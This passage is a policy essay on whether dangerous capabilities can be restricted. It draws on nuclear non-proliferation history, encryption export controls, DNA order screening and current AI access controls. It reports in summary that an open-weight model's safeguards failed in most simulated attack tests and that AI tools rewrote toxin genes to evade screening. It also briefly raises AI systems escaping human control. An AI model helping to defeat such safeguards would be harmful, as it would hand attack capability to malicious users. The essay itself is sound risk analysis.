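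Waiting to see how often people misuse a decisive capability could mean waiting for a disaster. Researchers can still study failed plots, smaller attacks and suspicious questions to AI models, but attackers try to stay hidden, and the most competent are probably the hardest to detect. The misuse rate will therefore remain partly a guess until it is too late for a better estimate to help, which is a reason to plan for a range of rates.

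### Accidents

Some disasters could happen by accident. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is over 99 per cent. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, but accidents with dangerous pathogens have happened. In 1979 workers at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace an air filter, and the anthrax that escaped killed at least 66 people. In 2003 and 2004, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS in their laboratories after the original epidemic had ended.

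Usually, fewer actors could cause an accident than could carry out an attack. Someone who knows how to make a germ but never makes it can't let it escape. But each laboratory that handles the germ may be much more dangerous than a typical person who only knows how to make it. If fifty laboratories each had a one-in-500 chance per year of causing a catastrophic leak, together they would be as dangerous as 100,000 people who each had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking.

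Screening people for bad intentions would do little to prevent accidents because, as Torres notes, good character seems to have no connection with avoiding mistakes. A government worried mainly about accidents would limit how many laboratories handle the germ and inspect them closely. If it worried mainly about malice, its controls would also have to cover people who had never worked in such a laboratory.

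## When has a dangerous technology been kept from spreading?

Premise 2 (many actors will obtain a decisive capability) and Premise 4 (ordinary restriction can't keep it from them for long) are partly claims about history. Nuclear weapons are the best test, because governments have tried to restrict them for about eighty years and historians have studied the attempt closely. These weapons have spread less than we would expect if either premise were true, but that depends on a physical fact about bomb material that may not hold for other technologies.

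### What secrecy can do

In Bostrom's story of easy nukes, secrecy fails because warning colleagues spreads the secret and because other people make the same discovery. The real Leo Szilard ran into both problems.

In early 1939 Szilard asked physicists in America and Europe not to publish measurements of the neutrons that fission releases, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway that spring. American physicists later did stop publishing on fission, but the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed. In 1942 he searched Western journals for responses to his own work, saw that the leading physicists had stopped writing about fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

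Secrecy had some effect on the German nuclear project. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was probably impure, decided it was unsuitable, and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this held back the project, which had other problems.

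Officials also misjudged which secrets mattered. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the US government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the bomb, within days of Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and cared a great deal about secrecy, supported publication because he wanted a clear line around what people could discuss. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the reactors at Hanford. Groves cut the passage from the second edition, but Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

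Even if everyone who knows a secret keeps it, others can rediscover it. If one team has a 5 per cent chance per year of making a discovery, the median wait is more than 13 years. If fifty such teams work independently, the median wait for the first success is about three months. A secret may therefore last for years in a small field but be rediscovered in a large one while people are still trying to protect it.

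### The plan for a single owner of uranium

By 1946 many American officials accepted that the United States couldn't keep the bomb to itself. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, pointed out that competent scientists everywhere knew the basic science. The government committee that oversaw their work, which included Groves, estimated that revealing the information needed to discuss international control might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

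Their proposal is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, after the two officials who led the work. It would have created a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and to run the mines, refineries and plants that produce fissile material. Nations could still have carried out safer activities, such as running small research reactors, under licence. The Authority would have spread its plants around the world so that no country would have most of them on its soil if the system broke down.

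The proposal went this far because inspection alone seemed hopeless. If any country could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to trace the output of every mine. Giving the Authority the sole right to mine it would make any other mine a violation, whatever its owners said it was for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* compares such a mine to a "red light". It also argues that an agency that only policed others would attract few good scientists and would soon know too little to recognise new dangers.

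Events in Iraq later supported their point about inspection. In the 1980s Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly with a method the Americans had used in the Second World War and then declassified. International inspectors were visiting Iraq's declared nuclear sites at the time, but discovered the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. But the plan had a technical flaw. The Authority was to lease national power stations "denatured" plutonium and uranium, which were supposed to be useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that experts at the time wrongly believed this was possible.

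Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a revised plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. He called it a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan had relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. He also left much of the mining and refining to private companies. The first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium, so the Americans could learn where it was and then withdraw having given up little.

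Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a plan that favored the Soviet Union. All countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and at the time only the United States had any. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan.

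Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American leaders wanted to keep their bombs to deter the Soviet army in Europe. They also expected their monopoly to last for years, because they thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium. The long quarrel over the veto mattered less than it seemed, since the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would have been war.

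Inspection was also a problem, and good will might not have solved it. Any inspection thorough enough to assure the Americans that there was no secret bomb programme would have revealed a great deal about Soviet defences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers use this history, cites the view that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. In *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, Zaidi recounts that Lilienthal himself later conceded that the approach had been misguided.

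The UN dissolved its commission in 1952. In 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites but doesn't own the world's uranium. The essay *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. The world tried ordinary restriction because central control had failed, so the following decades help test premise 4 by showing what ordinary restriction could do.

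### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive's (2025) history of a secret bomb-design experiment. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

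Around thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons and ten have built them, or about one in three over eighty years. That would be a terrible result if every nuclear state were likely to start a nuclear war, but it is far better than Kennedy feared. Restriction mainly held back the less determined states, though. Pakistan and North Korea put up with sanctions and great expense that would have made most governments stop.

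### The designs got out

Kennedy's officials had good reason to think that bomb designs couldn't be kept secret. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, later joined by a third, to design a nuclear bomb using only unclassified sources. The supervising committee communicated with them in writing so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had designed a plutonium bomb. A Livermore weapons designer told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly as large as the Hiroshima explosion.

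The experiment didn't show that anybody could do this. The three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they could get calculations run on Livermore's computers. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Los Alamos scientists had not. Most importantly, they did not have to build one. The project's report estimated that an imaginary country making five to ten bombs a year would need several hundred staff, and a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, or some $600 million in today's money. The Manhattan Project also spent far more on producing fissile material than on designing bombs. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford took more than four fifths of its budget, and Los Alamos took about 4 per cent.

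The *Progressive* case showed how hard it was to keep even the design of the hydrogen bomb secret. In March 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the bomb works by Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November. Publication doesn't seem to have given anyone a hydrogen bomb quickly. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so anyone who wants one still has to get fissile material.

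Abdul Qadeer Khan did more damage, because he sold the means of producing the material. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He took designs and lists of suppliers home, and Pakistan based its enrichment programme on them. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using workshops and middlemen in several countries. Libya also received a bomb design. In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its programme two months later.

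By then Libya had spent years buying equipment and still could not enrich uranium in useful amounts. Iran and North Korea, which had more engineers and more patience, eventually could. Khan's network therefore weakened the chokepoint without removing it. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had anticipated something like this, noting that the huge size and power use of the Oak Ridge separation plants were "not a law of nature". Centrifuges use about one fiftieth of the electricity for the same work and fit into ordinary industrial buildings, so they are much easier to hide.

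No terrorist group is known to have obtained enough fissile material for a bomb, though al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s, apparently from swindlers, and Aum Shinrikyo looked for it on a sheep station in Western Australia. Smugglers have occasionally had weapons-usable material. Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague in 1994, but the IAEA's rule of thumb is that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms. Because there have been so few serious attempts, the lack of successes is weak evidence about how a rich and competent group would do. Still, two groups with money and a strong motive made almost no progress, even though much of the design information was in libraries at the time.

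### Treaties, alliances and norms

The chokepoint can't be the whole explanation, because many states could get past it. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how to make nuclear weapons. Japan keeps more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium in the country, enough for about a thousand bombs by the IAEA's figure of roughly 8 kilograms each. It doesn't have nuclear weapons because its governments have decided against them.

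Most states have made that decision formally. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return they get help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the recognised nuclear states to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's own effect is hard to measure, because states that didn't want the bomb had little reason to refuse. It probably helped by reassuring states that their neighbours weren't building the bomb either.

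Alliances have clearer effects. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their nuclear weapons programmes. Both depended on American protection, so the threat of losing it was serious. West Germany and Japan could rely on American weapons without building their own. The effect of norms is harder to measure. Sweden had the industry to build a bomb and dropped the idea in the 1960s after years of public argument, though it also expected some informal American protection.

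These arrangements hold only as long as governments believe in them. SIPRI reports that influential people, including some world leaders, now advocate nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. Khotcholava (2026) finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses six months after the treaty's latest review conference. If American allies stopped trusting American protection, the scarcity of fissile material would do little to stop the richest of them from building nuclear weapons, and Kennedy's forecast could still come true, later than he expected.

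States have also used force to try to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025. Someone who defends premise 4 could say that a few powerful states have at times acted as a world authority, and that what succeeded was a weak form of central control. This is partly true, but these states never controlled one another, they failed to stop Pakistan and North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and nobody had to watch individual citizens. Bostrom thinks the worst cases would require much more control than this.

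### A weaker chokepoint

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which can't sustain an explosive chain reaction. If it could, anyone from 1950 onwards could have made a nuclear bomb by packing a few kilograms of ordinary uranium into a box of TNT. Enrichment plants would not have mattered, and governments would have had to control uranium itself.

Controlling uranium would still be much easier than controlling glass and batteries. Uranium mines are large and stay in one place, so governments could seize them and ban nuclear power. A lone attacker in 1950 would have struggled to get enough ore. But there are deposits in North America, the Soviet Union, China, India and several parts of Africa. Any state that had a mine, or an ally with one, could have had a bomb. Great powers might have held on to their colonies longer to control the deposits, and the Cold War blocs might have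 armed each other's rebels.

Poor countries would not have had missiles or long-range bombers, so they might have hidden bombs in ships. With dozens of possible culprits, the victim might not have known whom to retaliate against, so deterrence would have been weaker. There would probably have been many more nuclear states, and a city would occasionally have been destroyed. Civilisation could perhaps have survived this, because each bomb would have destroyed at most one city and needed its own uranium.

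If bombs could be made directly from ordinary uranium, a ban on nuclear power would have mattered a great deal. The world now mines about 60,000 tonnes of uranium a year, mostly for power stations. At 10 kilograms per bomb, that would be enough for six million bombs, and thieves who diverted only one part in 100,000 could make sixty a year. The real world can have a large uranium industry because ordinary uranium can't be used this way. Restrictions work much better at a step that few people need for legitimate purposes.

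### Encryption

Encryption had no chokepoint. It protects people far more than it harms them and was never a decisive capability, but the American attempt to restrict it shows what happens when a government tries to control pure information. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and generally limited exported software to keys of at most 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, few enough for a large organisation to search. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations.

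US export rules did not keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for strong encryption, and it soon spread overseas through the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules on software did not cover books. Volunteers abroad later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

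In 1993 the government also tried a compromise, the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but gave officials a way to obtain the keys. Few people bought it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could block the government's access. In January 2000 the government dropped most of its export limits.

The controls had some effect. For much of the decade ordinary users abroad had weak encryption in their web browsers, because they used what came with the software. But the people the government most wanted to stop could easily find stronger encryption. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weak versions, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

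### Screening DNA orders

Part of the system of closely monitored DNA suppliers that Bostrom proposed already exists. Scientists usually order DNA from companies, many of which compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, is a group of companies that have agreed to make these checks. It says its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

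Screening with 80 per cent coverage could stop fewer than 80 per cent of attackers, because honest customers choose suppliers by price and speed, while an attacker would look for one that doesn't screen. If one supplier in five didn't screen, someone who tried five at random would have a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. Screening can also miss dangerous orders. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them filled the order without breaking any law.

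AI has also made screening harder. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that protein-design software could rewrite the genes for known toxins so that screening programs often failed to recognise them. Before publishing, the team worked with screening companies on a fix, and the improved programs caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned genes that seemed most likely to produce a working toxin.

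The rules have lagged behind, and in early 2026 screening was still largely voluntary in most of the world. A 2024 American policy required scientists with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025, and in early 2026 two US senators, one from each party, introduced a bill that would require suppliers to screen.

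Screening is cheap compared with nuclear safeguards, and even with these gaps it would probably stop many careless or unskilled people. How long it stays effective depends on whether customers keep ordering DNA from companies. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen more than a hundredfold since about 2000, and some laboratories now make short pieces on their own benchtop machines. Manufacturers can build screening into these machines, but they would then have to stop owners from disabling it.

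### When restriction lasts

Five conditions seem to account for most of the difference between these cases.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | DNA synthesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Machines and chemicals, becoming more common |
| Few suppliers | A few states and firms | Any good programmer | Many firms, with most capacity in one group |
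| Costs that do not fall | Fell slowly | Copies are free | Fell more than a hundredfold |
| Visible activity | Mostly, though centrifuges are easier to hide | No | Orders are visible, benchtop work is not |
| States gain by cooperating | Mostly | No | Yes, but firms that screen bear the cost |
| Result | Ten states built them, no known group | Controls collapsed within a decade | Partial and mostly voluntary in early 2026 |

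The table has only three cases, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the early nuclear period is in a sense a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. The conditions also depend on one another. With few suppliers, governments can watch each of them closely, and if the activity is visible, states can check that others are keeping their promises, which makes cooperation less risky. The Soviet Union could not accept Baruch's inspectors, but both superpowers later backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limited them much less because it mainly restricted other countries.

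Falling costs can undo the other conditions. Suppose that a capability costs $600 million, about the price of the Nth Country's plutonium plants, and that a lone attacker can afford $100,000. The cost has to halve between twelve and thirteen times before the attacker can afford it. That takes about 250 years if the cost halves every twenty years, but only about 25 if it halves every two. The price of a given level of AI performance has recently been halving in less than two years. Restricting access for 25 years might still be worthwhile if a defence is likely to arrive in that time.

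The most important difference may be whether the dangerous thing can be copied. A thief who steals enough enriched uranium for one bomb has to steal more to make another, but a stolen program can be copied any number of times, and a living germ can be grown from a tiny sample. Controls on fissile material can therefore fail a few times and still prevent most of the spread, while a single leak of software or a germ can supply everyone who knows how to use it.

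## Can access to advanced AI be restricted for long?

Advanced AI is a current test of premise 4, the claim that restriction short of central control can't keep a dangerous capability from many actors for long. Companies and governments are limiting access to the most capable models, and researchers can measure how fast everyone else catches up. AI has something like a chokepoint, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. But the finished model is a file of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model. As far as anyone knows, no model is a decisive capability by itself, but people worry that one could help an ordinary person make a dangerous germ or break into the computers that run a power grid.

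### Chips, weights and safeguards

The most explicit plan for restriction is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The plan aims to keep advanced AI from terrorists and small pariah states, and borrows from controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The paper also proposes a form of deterrence between states racing to build AI.

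Its first element is compute security, under which governments would treat advanced AI chips rather like fissile material. They would enforce export controls, track where the chips are, report suspicious shipments to allies and check that owners really scrap their old chips. Manufacturers could also update the chips' built-in software so that each chip reveals its location.

Information security means protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft, including by a company's own staff. Companies would have to fix known flaws in their systems and watch for employees who might leak a model on principle, without making their researchers' work impossible. Finally, companies would add safeguards by training their models to refuse dangerous requests, looking for signs of misuse and checking who their customers are, much as DNA suppliers do.

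Each of these measures covers a gap in the others. Chip controls limit who can train a leading model, but someone who steals the weights doesn't need to train one. Safeguards work best while a company runs the model on its own computers, where it can see what people ask and close their accounts. If a developer releases an open-weight model, information security can no longer keep the weights from anyone, and whoever downloads them decides which safeguards to keep. A rival can also train its own model on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation, without access to the weights.

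None of this requires a world authority. The plan is ordinary restriction, done more thoroughly than anyone has yet done it for software, so if premise 4 is true, the plan will fail.

### Why a lasting ban gets harder to enforce

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind the plan. She agrees that AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, that society can't reliably stop them, and that even one could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that only a strict ban on access can manage the risk.

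Toner points out that the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, but once a model has reached a certain level of performance, the cost of matching it falls fast. She therefore distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. Slowing down the most advanced systems is a frontier target, and a government can pursue it by concentrating on the few developers with enormous computing clusters. Stopping novices from getting help with smallpox is a fixed-capability target. That help is just as dangerous when much better models exist, and every year more people can afford a model that provides it.

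To show how AI differs from nuclear weapons, she imagines that technological advances kept reducing how much uranium a bomb needed and how enriched it had to be. At first, governments could control the material by watching large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. With AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A lasting ban would therefore become more invasive and less effective.

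Toner's argument supports premise 4, although she opposes central control. Someone who thinks one misuse would end civilisation could accept her whole argument and conclude that governments must monitor people's laptops. She notes that some people concerned with AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term solution. She disagrees because she thinks society can use the time before a capability spreads to become more resilient.

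### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls that time an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming, usually because a leading model has or nearly has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. During the buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

For cyberattacks, Toner suggests teaching critical infrastructure operators about the threat, adding new AI abilities to widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests DNA screening, disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines or antivirals that work against many germs. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch. Much of the list doesn't involve AI, so the policy doesn't depend on good models beating bad ones.

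Better forecasts can start the buffer earlier, and limited restriction can extend it. Toner thinks it is valuable that companies keep new frontier models private and that open equivalents come out only months or years later. She has also found that many people who call for non-proliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. The real disagreement is with those who want to restrict a capability indefinitely.

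Toner doesn't promise that her approach will work. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Even a single threat could be too much if the buffer is very short or the defences are very hard to build. Somebody might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She has less faith in adaptation against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that kind of problem.

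A buffer is also useless if nobody acts during it. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already started, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices. The laboratory trial with 153 novices that summer found no clear benefit, so the warning may have been premature. But about a year after she wrote, DNA screening was still largely voluntary in most of the world.

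### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly measures how long a capability stays restricted. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

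The lags are somewhat longer for cyber skills. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks, some with published questions and some with secret ones.

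| Source | What it measures | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | A long attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
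| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. AISI gave models 70 separate cyber tasks, ranging from some that a technically minded beginner could do to some that normally take an expert. It also had them attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in these tests, was further behind on the long attack than on the separate tasks. This might mean that open models are worse at sustained planning, but AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks. The networks also had no active defenders.

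Whether the test questions are secret probably matters too. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make a model look better than it is. If open-weight developers do this more, or benefit from it more, tests with published questions will understate how far behind they are. An attacker's problem resembles a secret question, so the longer lags found with secret questions may be the better guide.

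The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It then grew by a day every day because nobody published a better open-weight model. A figure taken on release day therefore understates the usual lag of open models.

Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, and he points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The buffer in Toner's argument may therefore be longer than the lag in the table, because a developer can warn defenders, or give them access, before it releases a model to everyone.

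The estimates show no clear trend. AISI had measured cyber lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to about four in May 2026. But every estimate in the table is under a year, which is a short time to rebuild a hospital's computer system and far too short to put better ventilation in every public building.

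### How fast the price falls

Toner's claim about falling costs fits the recent figures well. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

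At that rate the price halves roughly every three months. But Roodman and Bye found that it falls fastest at first, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Suppose that a task costs $1 million when a model can first do it. The table shows the later price if it falls 13-fold every year, and if the rate of decline instead slows evenly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years and then stays there.

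| Time since a model could first do the task | Price at a steady rate | Price at a slowing rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 year | $77,000 | $27,000 |
| 2 years | $5,900 | $2,800 |
| 3 years | $460 | $600 |
| 4 years | $35 | $130 |

The slowing rate is worse for defenders at first, since the price drops 37-fold in the year when they most need it to stay high. By the third year the difference hardly matters, because a teenager with a part-time job could afford either price. In the earlier example of a $600 million capability and an attacker with $100,000, defenders had about 25 years if the cost halved every two years. If it fell 13-fold a year, they would have less than three and a half years.

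These prices are for running a model that already exists, while Toner's argument also concerns the cost of building one. They were measured on exam questions and puzzles. An attack would also require equipment, repeated attempts and someone who could judge the work, and those costs don't fall 13-fold a year. The price of running a model matters most after someone has published the weights, because it then largely determines how many people can use them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match what frontier models could do a year or less earlier.

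An open-weight model can cost very little to use. A long attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. DeepSeek's model was less capable, so the prices aren't for the same quality of work.

### What chip controls can reach

A control on chips works best if progress depends mainly on having more of them. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of designing and training models, has contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Customs controls cannot stop better methods from spreading through published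 papers or through people who change jobs.

This makes it hard to write rules that stay relevant. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The next administration dropped it that May. If the rule had survived, most of the 2026 Claude models would have fallen below its threshold. Lowering the threshold every year would catch more models, but also more harmless ones, which is the problem Toner predicts.

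Chips still matter a great deal. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to discover better methods. Chinese companies that couldn't import the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened controls by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

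*The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Since Moonshot makes the leading open-weight model, that could add months to the lag. It would add less if other Chinese companies kept up their pace and published their weights. So a control might delay the spread of a given capability even if it can't prevent it, and Toner favours this limited kind of restriction.

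Smugglers also get chips past the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that they moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 per chip, ignoring the cost of servers, that would be about 100,000 chips. Toner writes that the clusters for training frontier models may contain hundreds of thousands of chips, so smuggling on this scale is a serious weakness even when the controls are meant to limit frontier training. She considers export controls useless against a terrorist who wants eight chips in a basement.

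### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 made this a practical question. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is about as close as anyone has come to deliberately using an adaptation buffer, and the buffer lasted less than five months. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) warned in the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and that anyone could download it.

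Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3's safeguards failed in most of their simulated tests, while the same attempts failed against Anthropic's models. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. GLM-5.3 seems comparable to Mythos Preview on one measure. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

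Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and meanwhile gave the model to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai argued that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of depending on a few companies to choose who gets them. Critics replied that safeguards are harder to enforce after people have downloaded the model. The two-week delay added only about a tenth to the time that defenders had already had.

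The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the warning was overdone. Blanco cites Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is some evidence against an immediate wave of disasters, but weak evidence about the longer run, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used and a careful attack can take months to prepare. It is also weak evidence about biology, where a single successful attack could matter far more.

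A ban on open-weight models would sacrifice their benefits. According to AISI, users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a task, and rely on a version that the developer can't change or withdraw. Some safety research, including some at AISI, needs direct access to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. Others value open models as a check on concentrated power. Both sides of the dispute have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

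It is also unclear what an American ban would accomplish. Mozilla writes that Washington considered one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could stop American companies from publishing weights or hosting other people's, but it couldn't stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing theirs, or delete the copies people already have. On Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing every American open-weight model on 3 December would therefore have left the gap between open-weight models and the frontier at 93 days.

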